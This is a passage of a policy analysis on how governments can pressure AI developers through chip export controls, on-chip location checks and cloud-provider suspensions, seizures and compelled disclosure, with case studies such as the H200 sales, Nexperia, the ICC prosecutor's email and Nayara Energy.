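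Congress may soon tighten the equipment controls. The MATCH Act would restrict older lithography machines as well as the newest, along with advanced etching tools. As introduced in April 2026, it gave American allies 150 days to adopt similar rules before Washington applied its own to their companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Lawmakers have since softened the provision on servicing, so companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face a ban. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill and two others on AI chips to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. None of the three was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half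 a century.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have restricted AI chip exports worldwide by sorting countries into three tiers. Buyers in 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could import chips without a licence if they met certain conditions. Most other countries could expect approval up to a national cap. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial.

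The middle tier included several EU members, such as Poland, that do not appear in the list of allies in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS still allowed a buyer in this tier to import chips outside the cap each year, up to a total processing performance of 26.9 million points. An H100 counts for about 16,000 points, so the allowance was about 1,700 H100s. Large cloud companies could get a single authorisation to build data centres in many countries, but they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

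The framework would also have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt. Without this requirement, a country that could not import enough chips to train a frontier model might have imported the trained model instead.

For a developer in a middle-tier country, access to chips would have depended largely on its government's relations with Washington, though companies that accepted American security and reporting conditions could have obtained larger allocations.

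Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but shortly before that date BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework and planned to rescind it. Many accounts call this announcement the rescission, as does the title of Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but the formal repeal came only with the rule of November 2026, which removed the tiers and the control on weights. In the 18 months between, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

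The replacement is narrower. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes to China. They also need one to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million points of processing performance. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

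Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the five-country requirement if exporters file monthly reports on the shipments. A Malaysian developer may therefore find it easier to rent from an American cloud provider in Kuala Lumpur than to buy the same chips. Renting would protect the developer if a chip licence were refused, but Washington could cut off its access faster, through the provider.

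### Selling access: the H20 and H200

A government can also allow chip exports in return for a share of the revenue. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with the US export limits of October 2023. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20. That summer the government allowed sales, then said it expected 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia sold few H20s on these terms. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* puts H20 revenue in Nvidia's third quarter at about $50 million.

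In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more capable chip. A BIS rule published in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Chinese buyers had to pass checks, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number sent to American customers. The chips also had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the US government could collect a 25 per cent import tariff.

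A tariff puts much less pressure on a buyer than a refusal to sell. If chips make up 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre and the seller passes on the whole tariff, the data centre becomes 15 per cent more expensive, which a rich developer can afford. A revenue share or tariff may also make a later threat to stop sales less believable, because the government would lose income by carrying it out. But the rules for the H20 and H200 changed so often that no buyer could safely plan a large data centre around them.

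Beijing then imposed its own restrictions on the purchases. Before the first deliveries, officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what for. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that regulators considered making imports conditional on buying Chinese accelerators. Washington eventually approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but the companies held back from buying after guidance from their government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By November 2026, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

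Beijing could do this without publishing a ban, because officials can hold up import approvals, and a company that depends on them for other permits has good reason to follow their informal advice. China wanted to build up its own chip industry, and it reportedly feared that the H200s contained hidden vulnerabilities, since they had all passed through American hands. The refusal also weakened Washington's position, because a threat to withhold chips has little effect on a government that is already turning them away. But it left Chinese developers without better hardware.

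Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of this generation to China for the quarter ending in October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping these chips, both the H20 and the H200, and gave no reason. At the end of 2026 the United States still formally permitted the sales, but China was blocking most imports and Nvidia was not selling. One of the bills attached to the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would also bar sales of the next, more powerful generation to China for at least 18 months.

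### Nexperia

The dispute over Nexperia shows how quickly a supply cut can harm buyers who hold little stock. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and other products. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government and a court in Amsterdam took control away from Wingtech and suspended the Chinese chief executive, to prevent a transfer of operations to China. On 4 October Beijing stopped exports of Nexperia's finished chips. About 70 per cent of the company's shipments had come from a single plant in Dongguan, China, and carmakers soon ran short.

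China eased the ban in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order after talks. The court's measures stayed in place (Jacobs, *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*). China's pressure therefore brought a partial concession in less than two months. To end the shortage, a minister could suspend the government's order but could not tell the judges to drop the case.

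By then the company had split in two. The European side stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese side, citing unpaid bills, and planned a $300 million expansion in Malaysia. The Chinese side found other wafers and had restarted the Dongguan plant by September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Each side has replaced part of what the other used to provide, at considerable cost. IO+'s *Nexperia parent company risks (reputational) damage* (2026) describes job losses at Nexperia and massive losses at Wingtech.

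The dispute was still unresolved at the end of 2026. In May, Wingtech sued Nexperia in a Chinese court for 8 billion yuan (about €1 billion) under China's law against foreign sanctions, according to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026). In November, Nexperia brought a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam, which Wingtech rejects. The Amsterdam court then imposed further restrictions on Wingtech, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

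### How fast a cut-off works

An AI developer without new chips has more time than a carmaker without parts, because its existing chips keep working. Let $f$ be the share of its chips that fail each year and $g$ the factor by which its rivals' compute grows each year. If the developer starts level with its rivals and receives no new chips, its compute relative to theirs after $t$ years is

$$r(t) = \left(\frac{1-f}{g}\right)^t .$$

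Suppose that $g = 2.5$, the yearly growth factor that Epoch AI finds in sales of computing power, and that 10 per cent of the developer's chips fail each year, a round number chosen for illustration. After one year the developer has 0.9 times its original compute and its rivals have 2.5 times theirs, so it has 36 per cent as much as they do. After two years it has 13 per cent as much.

The effect is much smaller in the first months. The developer is still at 92 per cent after one month and 77 per cent after three, and drops below 50 per cent after about eight. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

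| Case | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips, 10% fail yearly, rivals grow 2.5-fold | 36% | 13% |
| The same, but no chips fail | 40% | 16% |
| The same, but 30% fail yearly | 28% | 8% |
| The same, but rivals grow only 1.5-fold | 60% | 36% |
| The developer's compute still grows 1.5-fold a year from other sources | 60% | 36% |
| The developer keeps pace for six months from stock, then gets nothing | 60% | 22% |

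A developer cut off from new chips falls behind mainly because its rivals keep adding chips, and much less because its own chips fail. A cut-off therefore hurts most when the industry is expanding fast, and least when everyone is short of chips. Rented compute, smuggled chips, domestic substitutes or a stockpile all lengthen the time before the developer is seriously harmed. Losing spare parts and technical support shortens that time, because more chips fail. The harm can also come early if the developer has borrowed money for a new data centre and the chips do not arrive.

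Barnett cites estimates that better training methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the low end, a developer with 0.9 times its original chips could do after a year what would have taken 2.7 times its original compute at the start. Its rivals benefit too, so it still falls to 36 per cent of their effective compute unless it finds methods that they lack. A state can therefore make a developer fall behind by denying it chips, but this may only delay the developer in reaching a dangerous capability.

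This makes denying chips a clumsy way to coerce a developer. A developer facing a demand has months to go to court or wait for officials to change their minds, as American officials did over the H20. If it gives in after a year, its compute would have to grow nearly sevenfold in the next year to catch up with its rivals, whose compute would grow 2.5-fold in that year. A threat to deny chips probably has more effect before the cut-off begins, when the developer can still avoid the whole loss.

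### Control after sale

Most of this delay disappears if a state can control chips a developer already has. In the formula, switching them all off raises $f$ to 1, and the developer's compute immediately falls to zero.

The law already gives the US government a weak version of this control. Under the November 2026 rule, the owner of a data centre abroad may need BIS authorisation if it starts renting out installed chips to Chinese companies. Owners who already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. They may comply for fear of losing future deliveries, but the rule's legal basis is uncertain. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service was outside its export regulations.

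Technical controls on chips include location verification, which is already in use and shows roughly where a chip is, and remote disabling, which turns a chip off from a distance. Another is the hardware licence, which Ansari reviews, though the technology is still immature. A state could disable a licensed chip by not renewing its licence, without sending a shutdown command.

Nvidia's location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from one of the company's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds, which includes the trip there and back, means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer unless another machine answers in its place.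 Cryptographic identities built into newer chips guard against such substitution. The method relies on these chips' confidential-computing features, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

Nvidia offers the check as part of Fleet Intelligence, a program that data-centre operators install to monitor their chips. The program only reads data and cannot turn a chip off. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a smuggler could decline to install the program when it was voluntary. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require the program from all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but it had set no penalties and no public date for the requirement.

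The program covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time, a small fraction of the world's AI chips. A chip's location also does not show who is using it, a point that TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) makes about companies that rent chips abroad without importing any hardware.

The Chip Security Act, another of the bills attached to the defence package, would require some form of checking for advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee passed a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Its sponsors presented it as requiring location verification, but the text let the Commerce Department choose among methods including software, hardware and periodic inspections. That version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). The department would have had up to a year to impose the requirement.

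Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need to be random, because an owner who knows the date can move chips in advance. Rehman does not claim legal expertise, but the point is sound.

Industry first argued that the technology was not ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

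### Do such features protect the buyer?

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and said that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in the company's chips, apparently referring to the H20. Nvidia denied it. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber, the company's chief security officer, wrote that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He was also answering American policymakers who wanted such features, which he argued would help hackers. Nvidia's GPUs also run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, so a flaw in a shutdown mechanism could cause harm outside AI.

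Supporters of location checks reply that the checks can help honest buyers. A data centre in Malaysia that can prove its chips are still there gives officials less reason to refuse the next licence. Without that proof, smuggling by a few companies may lead Washington to restrict everyone in the country, as it did with the five-country requirement. TRT World reports that security specialists think location checks can work without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data.

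Reber's argument applies much more strongly to remote disabling than to a program that reports a location. But location records help a coercing state, because they show which data centres matter most to a developer and whether it has spare capacity elsewhere. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to a cloud service run by Nvidia, an American company, so the United States could probably order Nvidia to hand over whatever it stores there. The terms can also change after the sale. Nvidia introduced the program as a management tool for operators in December 2025 and made it a condition for many foreign customers within a year.

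The consequence of a failed check matters most to a buyer. If the failure leads to a report and an inspector's visit, the buyer can explain itself and keep working in the meantime. If it stops the chip, a mistake or a political decision has the same effect as proven smuggling. A remote-disabling feature makes the buyer easier to coerce even if no hacker ever gets in, because the government with authority over the manufacturer may be able to order its use. Open code and checks that the owner can inspect reduce the fear of a hidden switch, but they don't stop a government from using a switch that has been openly declared.

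### Changed conduct or faster substitution?

American officials have defended chip controls as a way to slow China's military modernisation and keep an American lead in AI. They have rarely offered to lift the controls in return for a specific change in China's behaviour, so the controls were mostly a means of denial rather than coercion. The main test of the controls is whether Chinese developers have less compute than they would have had without them, which nobody can observe directly.

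Some evidence suggests that the controls hurt Chinese companies. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China". The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* also describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia chips that Washington bans from China. If the study is right, the controls have serious gaps, but Chinese developers also still preferred Nvidia's chips to domestic ones, despite four years of restrictions and official encouragement to buy Chinese.

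The evidence for substitution is mixed too. Asianet Newsable reports that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to under 8 per cent in the first nine months of 2025. It calls this a collapse in revenue from China, but its own figures show sales there rising from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024. The share fell because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew much faster, so the fall is weak evidence that Chinese buyers had found a replacement.

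Huawei's chips are a better sign of the effect of the American bans. Tom's Hardware describes them as increasingly serviceable, though still slower than Nvidia's, and says that American officials came to believe the bans were speeding up their development. That belief was part of the reason Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. China's reluctance to accept the H200 suggests that the change of policy came too late, or that Beijing wanted independence from American chips whatever Washington did. China had subsidised its chip industry for years before the 2022 controls, so the controls cannot explain all of the industry's progress.

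At first, Chinese companies often rented American chips in other countries instead of replacing them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the Diffusion Framework, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. Renting gave these companies compute quickly but left them exposed to further American restrictions.

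The controls have changed the conduct of companies and governments caught between Washington and Beijing more clearly than they have changed China's. Nvidia first called kill switches and backdoors unacceptable, but later required location checks, though without any ability to disable chips. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. These companies and governments knew roughly what Washington wanted, could do it without great harm to themselves, and risked losing future access to chips if they didn't. Beijing had no comparable offer of access in return for changing its conduct.

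The controls have cost American sellers less than the value of the blocked sales, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, but Nvidia said that it expected no effect on total revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If supply catches up with demand, each blocked sale will reduce revenue, and American chip companies will have more reason to oppose the controls.

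## Pressure through cloud providers and data-centre hosts

A developer whose cloud account is suspended can lose all its compute by the end of the day, whereas a chip embargo takes months to hurt it. Cloud providers are therefore an obvious target for a government that wants quick results, but several other companies can also stop a rented data centre from operating.

### Who can interrupt rented compute

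The cloud provider has the most direct control because it runs the system that grants access to the machines, but it may not own the building. In May 2026, representatives of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into dependence on foreign technology. According to the hearing transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), AWS used fifteen data centres in France and owned none. Google rented space at three sites, and Microsoft also leased. A French order to the owner of a building could stop the machines without involving the provider.

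| Who can interrupt | How | Who can order it | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Suspends the account | Provider's home state, host state, other states where it does business | Training and service, within hours |
| Building owner | Shuts the site or keeps staff out | Host state | The same, along with every other tenant |
| Grid operator | Limits or disconnects the power | Host state | Everything, once backup power runs out |
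| Network carriers | Block traffic or cut links | Host state, states that the cables cross | Users, though training may continue |
| Software suppliers | Withhold updates, licences or support | Supplier's home state | Little at first, then security |

Host states usually gain influence over a data centre's electricity supply before it opens, because it needs a grid connection. Google plans to build a data centre near Châteauroux in central France. The prefect, who represents the national government locally, co-chairs the project's steering committee, and the two grid companies attend. Governments can also acquire the means to cut power later. A Texas law of 2025 requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. The law is meant to spare households from blackouts, but with some other legal basis, the state could use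 the equipment already installed to punish a developer.

Cutting a data centre's external network connection stops less of the developer's work. The chips in a training cluster exchange data mainly with each other, so a training run can continue for a while if its data is on site. But the developer's engineers may be unable to supervise it, and outside users lose the service unless the developer can redirect them to another data centre.

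The effect of losing software updates is disputed. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, told the inquiry that systems without updates do not stop overnight and that serious risk takes six months or more to build up. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, cited an estimate by France's cybersecurity agency that attackers need five days on average to find and exploit an unpatched flaw, and said other professionals had told her 24 hours. Both may be right, since a computer can run for years with a flaw that an intruder could exploit within days, but the time attackers need matters more to a developer with valuable weights on the machine.

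### From an order to a suspended account

Suppose the US government puts a European AI developer on a sanctions list. The developer's American cloud provider checks its customers against the new list and finds a match. Its lawyers check whether the sanctions cover the service and whether any exemption applies. If the service is covered and not exempt, an engineer disables the developer's credentials and stops its machines. This might take a few hours or a few days, most of it spent on legal work.

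Developers save the state of a training run at regular intervals, so they should lose only a few hours of work if the run stops suddenly. But if the cloud provider suspends the account that holds the saved files, the developer can't reach them and may have to start again.

The provider can restore a suspended account as quickly as it cut off access only if the chips are still free, and in a tight market it may soon rent them to someone else. Ben Richardson of CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, told British MPs that its orders awaiting delivery had grown from $23 billion to $55 billion in one quarter of 2025 (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). With so much demand ahead of it, a suspended developer could spend months looking for tens of thousands of chips elsewhere.

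A government can make a provider cut off a customer or disclose the customer's data, or it can seize the equipment. Each action requires a different kind of legal authority.

### Cutting off service

Sanctions are the broadest legal basis for cutting off a customer. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the US president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and forbid Americans to provide services to anyone on a sanctions list. EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU, and other companies for the business they do there. Export controls can have the same effect for particular technologies, and the state where a data centre is located may be able to use its own telecommunications or security laws. A sanctioned customer can apply for an exemption, ask to come off the list or go to court, but it usually goes without the service in the meantime.

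Sanctions also encourage providers to be overcautious. A provider that keeps serving a listed customer risks prosecution, while one that cuts off a customer unnecessarily mostly risks a contract dispute. A state may therefore get more compliance than its law requires.

The best-known case concerns Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. According to the Justice Info article *Life under sanctions*, he came under US sanctions through an executive order of 6 February 2025. In May, the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to the Swiss provider Proton Mail. The Nexa mailing list at the Polytechnic University of Turin reproduced the passage (Nexa, 2025).

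Microsoft disputes part of this account. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, but had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated that the measures did not include ending services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

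These statements do not make clear who decided to disconnect Khan. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told the Business and Trade Committee that the ICC had made the decision, and compared the court to a parliament that manages its own email accounts. Microsoft later asked for the record to be changed, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. No one disputes that Khan lost his account after the sanctions, that Microsoft took part in the discussions, or that the court as a whole kept its service.

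The evidence is clearer for Judge Guillou, another ICC official under US sanctions. Google Cloud's public affairs director in France confirmed under oath to the French inquiry that Guillou could not open a Gmail account as a private person. Sanctions on a person can therefore block them from services unrelated to their employer.

The ICC has since reportedly decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative. Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* links the decision to fears that the US would sanction the whole court.

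Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, within ten days of the EU placing the company under sanctions on 18 July 2025. The EU listed Nayara mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of it. Nayara said the suspension kept it from its own data and from tools for which it held fully paid licences (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). It also said that Microsoft had acted solely on its own interpretation of the sanctions (WorldECR, *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension*, 2025).

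Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court for breach of contract under India's arbitration law. WorldECR (2025) reports that Microsoft restored the services two days after the court issued notice, before the scheduled hearing. The court recorded only that the immediate problem had been solved and that Nayara could return if it recurred, although ThePrint quotes Nayara as saying that the court disposed of the case in the company's favour. The court therefore didn't settle whether EU law had required the suspension. Microsoft resumed service while the sanctions were still in force, which suggests that the law allowed it some discretion or that it found a lawful arrangement.

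Neither India, where the customer was, nor the United States, where Microsoft has its headquarters, had imposed these sanctions. A developer that checked only the law of its provider's home state would have missed this risk. The case also shows that a local court can help quickly, at least when the provider has a large business in the country.

Neither the ICC nor Nayara develops AI. One official can change his email provider in a day, and Nayara was back online within two weeks of the listing. A developer that lost a training cluster would find it much harder to move. Software was also only part of Nayara's trouble. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the company's reduced output to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Washington's June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models is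 a closer case, but it applied to the developer and affected cloud customers only because they lost access to the models.

### Compelled disclosure

A state can obtain information from a provider without interrupting its service. The main US law on this is the CLOUD Act of March 2018, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control, even if they store it abroad. A University of Cologne legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry concluded that the law covers data centres in the EU, according to Digital Magazin's *Cloud*.

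Investigators using the Act generally need a judge to find probable cause that files or messages contain evidence of a crime before they can obtain the content. The legal standard for account details is lower. Providers can challenge an order, and courts may weigh a conflict with foreign law under the principle of comity, or respect for other countries' legal systems.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the US government compel providers to help it collect foreign intelligence on non-Americans abroad, without a separate warrant for each person. Executive Order 12333 directs the intelligence agencies and does not by itself oblige a company to hand anything over, although the French Sénat also lists it among the American powers to compel disclosure.

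Other governments have similar powers. An EU regulation on electronic evidence, adopted in 2023, allows authorities in one member state to order a provider to produce data wherever it is stored, normally within ten days. China's Data Security Law, by contrast, forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A provider that operates in both the EU and China can therefore receive an order it cannot obey without breaking another country's law.

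The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, as a witness at a French Senate hearing on government purchasing on 10 June 2025. Senators asked him about data from UGAP, a central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public bodies (heise online's *Not sovereign*). He could not guarantee under oath that US authorities would never receive French citizens' data without French consent, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes his testimony as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

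The admission was about what the law requires, and Microsoft says such disclosures hardly ever happen. At the National Assembly's hearing a year later, Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said the company had never given a foreign authority data belonging to a French public-sector customer. She knew of one case involving a private company in the previous three years. AWS said it had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States.

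Chatelain asked three times whether the companies would have to comply once they had exhausted their appeals. Google said it obeys judges in every country where it operates, while Microsoft and AWS gave no direct answer. The inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, doubted the figures because American secrecy rules allow Google to report intelligence requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. AWS said its count included secret requests, but outsiders can't check these figures.

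An AI developer stores its weights, research files and users' conversations with a cloud provider. The CLOUD Act is probably a poor tool for taking a competitor's model, because investigators would have to connect the weights to a crime. Intelligence law allows a wider range of purposes. If the developer encrypts its stored files and alone holds the keys, the provider can hand over only unreadable copies. However, the weights must be in usable form on the chips while the model runs.

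### Seizure and requisition

Police can seize servers as evidence, and courts can order the forfeiture of property used in a crime. Many states can also requisition goods in an emergency, which means taking or directing them for public use. A Dutch minister used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to block decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia without taking ownership of the company.

These seizure powers have firmer limits than sanctions do. Constitutions and investment treaties often require compensation, and courts may insist on clear authority from the legislature. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without such authority. Seizure is also hard to hide, and in a shared data centre it would disrupt customers uninvolved in the dispute.

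A state that seizes a data centre gets the chips, but the files stored there may be encrypted. It would also need engineers, spare parts and control of the software. A state can put pressure on a developer more easily by ordering the provider to suspend the developer's account, so seizure makes most sense for a government that wants the compute for itself.

A government could also seize a data centre to protect the people who depend on it. Latombe asked AWS to state in writing whether its contracts allowed for the nationalisation of its European cloud company, or at least the company's buildings, if the US government ordered a shutdown. A takeover could preserve the hardware, but it would keep the service running only if the local staff already had the code and keys.

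### Remedies and the order to the parent company

Providers have responded to these worries with new services and promises. Most of them protect well against accidents and commercial disputes, but an order from the provider's home government to its parent company is harder to guard against.

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with the first data centres in Germany. AWS says that everything needed to run it is in the EU, including staff, managers and a copy of the source code, and that it would keep working if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. But Amazon still owns it. If the US government ordered Amazon to cut off a customer, the European managers might have to choose between Amazon's instructions and local law. AWS says it has set up the European business so that German and EU law come first, and it cites a study in which the Dutch justice ministry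 called a forced interruption improbable. No real order has tested the arrangement. Local staffing also might not prevent disclosure of customer data, since an American court could still find that Amazon controls the data.

S3NS is a French cloud service based on Google's technology and run by the French defence company Thales. Google holds 5 per cent of the shares and a non-voting observer's seat. Google places updates on an isolated server, and Thales alone decides whether to install them. An order to Google would therefore stop new updates without switching off the machines. Thales has promised to keep the service going for twelve months if there is a problem with updates. S3NS has held SecNumCloud certification, France's strictest standard for cloud services, since December 2025.

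Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini created to offer Microsoft's technology, has no shareholding link with Microsoft, but it had not yet received the certification by May 2026. Both clouds can keep running for a time after an order to their American technology supplier, though their software would become outdated. They also give the French government more influence, especially S3NS, because the French state is the largest shareholder in Thales. A French developer worried about its own government would therefore gain little from switching to them.

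Customers can go further and run a provider's software on their own machines with no outside connection. Google and Microsoft both sell such systems. This is the strongest protection against an order to the parent company because, as Google's representative noted to the inquiry, nobody can disconnect a system that is already disconnected. But it covers only the hardware the customer already has. Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that Microsoft's version, Azure Local, can run disconnected for a period and for certain types of work. A developer training a frontier model would also have to buy, house and maintain tens of thousands of chips, and would lose much of the convenience of renting from a cloud provider.

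Microsoft has promised its European public-sector customers that it will challenge demands for their data in court, and Milward said the company was ready to defend government customers in US courts "all the way to the extreme end." Legal challenges are more useful against disclosure than against a cut-off, because a provider can often withhold data while a judge considers the case, whereas sanctions take effect at once and leave the customer without service unless a court suspends them. The promise offers no further protection once the provider loses its last appeal, and private AI developers may not have it in their contracts.

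Providers also argue that a shutdown would harm their own business. De Bilbao said it would be suicidal for a company investing as heavily in Europe as Microsoft. That is a good reason to believe Microsoft would resist, but it might not have a choice.

Under a code escrow arrangement, a third party holds a copy of the software and releases it if the supplier stops providing the service. Google has made a related promise to give customers access to its code after an interruption, so that those with enough engineers can keep the service running themselves. Its representative admitted this would not be simple. Waiting until after an interruption is also a problem, because an order that forbids Google to serve a customer may also forbid it to send that customer technology. Escrow works against an order to the parent company only if someone else already holds the code and the right to use it,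 and even then it does not provide the chips needed to run the code.

Some contracts require notice. AWS promises customers of its sovereign cloud twelve months' warning before it ends any service. That gives a developer that needs 60 days to move enough time if AWS withdraws for commercial reasons. But if a government orders AWS to suspend service within days, the developer has only those days to move, whatever the contract says. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost Anthropic's models in June 2026.

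Other contract terms can shorten the time needed to leave a provider. AWS and Google no longer charge customers to move their data out when they switch providers. Google also says that, where the law permits, it warns users before cutting them off and explains how to move their files. A developer could ask for both policies in writing, along with a duty to notify it of government demands. These terms help only before the account closes, and they help more with moving files than with replacing compute.

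Data embassies are another approach. Under an agreement signed in 2017, Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the rooms without Estonia's consent. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would offer comparable status to foreign governments and companies. Such status limits searches and seizures by the host state, but the site still depends on the host's power and networks. If an American provider runs the machines, the status does not protect against an order to the provider's parent company. States can also negotiate such status more easily than companies can.

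Moving data far away can still protect it, as Ukraine found in 2022. AWS told the French inquiry that within hours of the Russian invasion it had helped 42 Ukrainian authorities protect more than ten petabytes of data by moving it out of reach of attack. A developer could move its model weights in the same way, but not its computing capacity.

### The EU's sovereignty rules

The European Commission has developed eight criteria for judging how independent the cloud services it buys are. They cover ownership and strategy, applicable law, data and AI, operations, the supply chain, technology, security and environmental sustainability. In April 2026 it gave contracts to four groups made up mostly of European providers. According to Google's testimony, the Commission chose S3NS as part of a consortium for its own sensitive needs, so these purchases do not exclude American technology.

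On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, part of a wider package that Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) describes. The Act would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. Digital Magazin gives the main requirements and the share of government data that the Commission expects at each level:

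- Level 1 requires data centres in Europe and would cover 70 per cent of government data.
- Level 2 requires that no state outside the EU can shut the service down remotely, and would cover 20 per cent.
- Level 3 requires headquarters and control in the EU, with staff who hold European nationality, and would cover 9 per cent.
- Level 4 has further requirements on hardware. The other figures leave about 1 per cent for it.

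On these figures, most government data could stay with providers that a foreign state can order to cut off service. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Warso and Irion (2026) conclude that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build European alternatives. They object that it presents dependence as a question of sovereignty but regulates it as information security.

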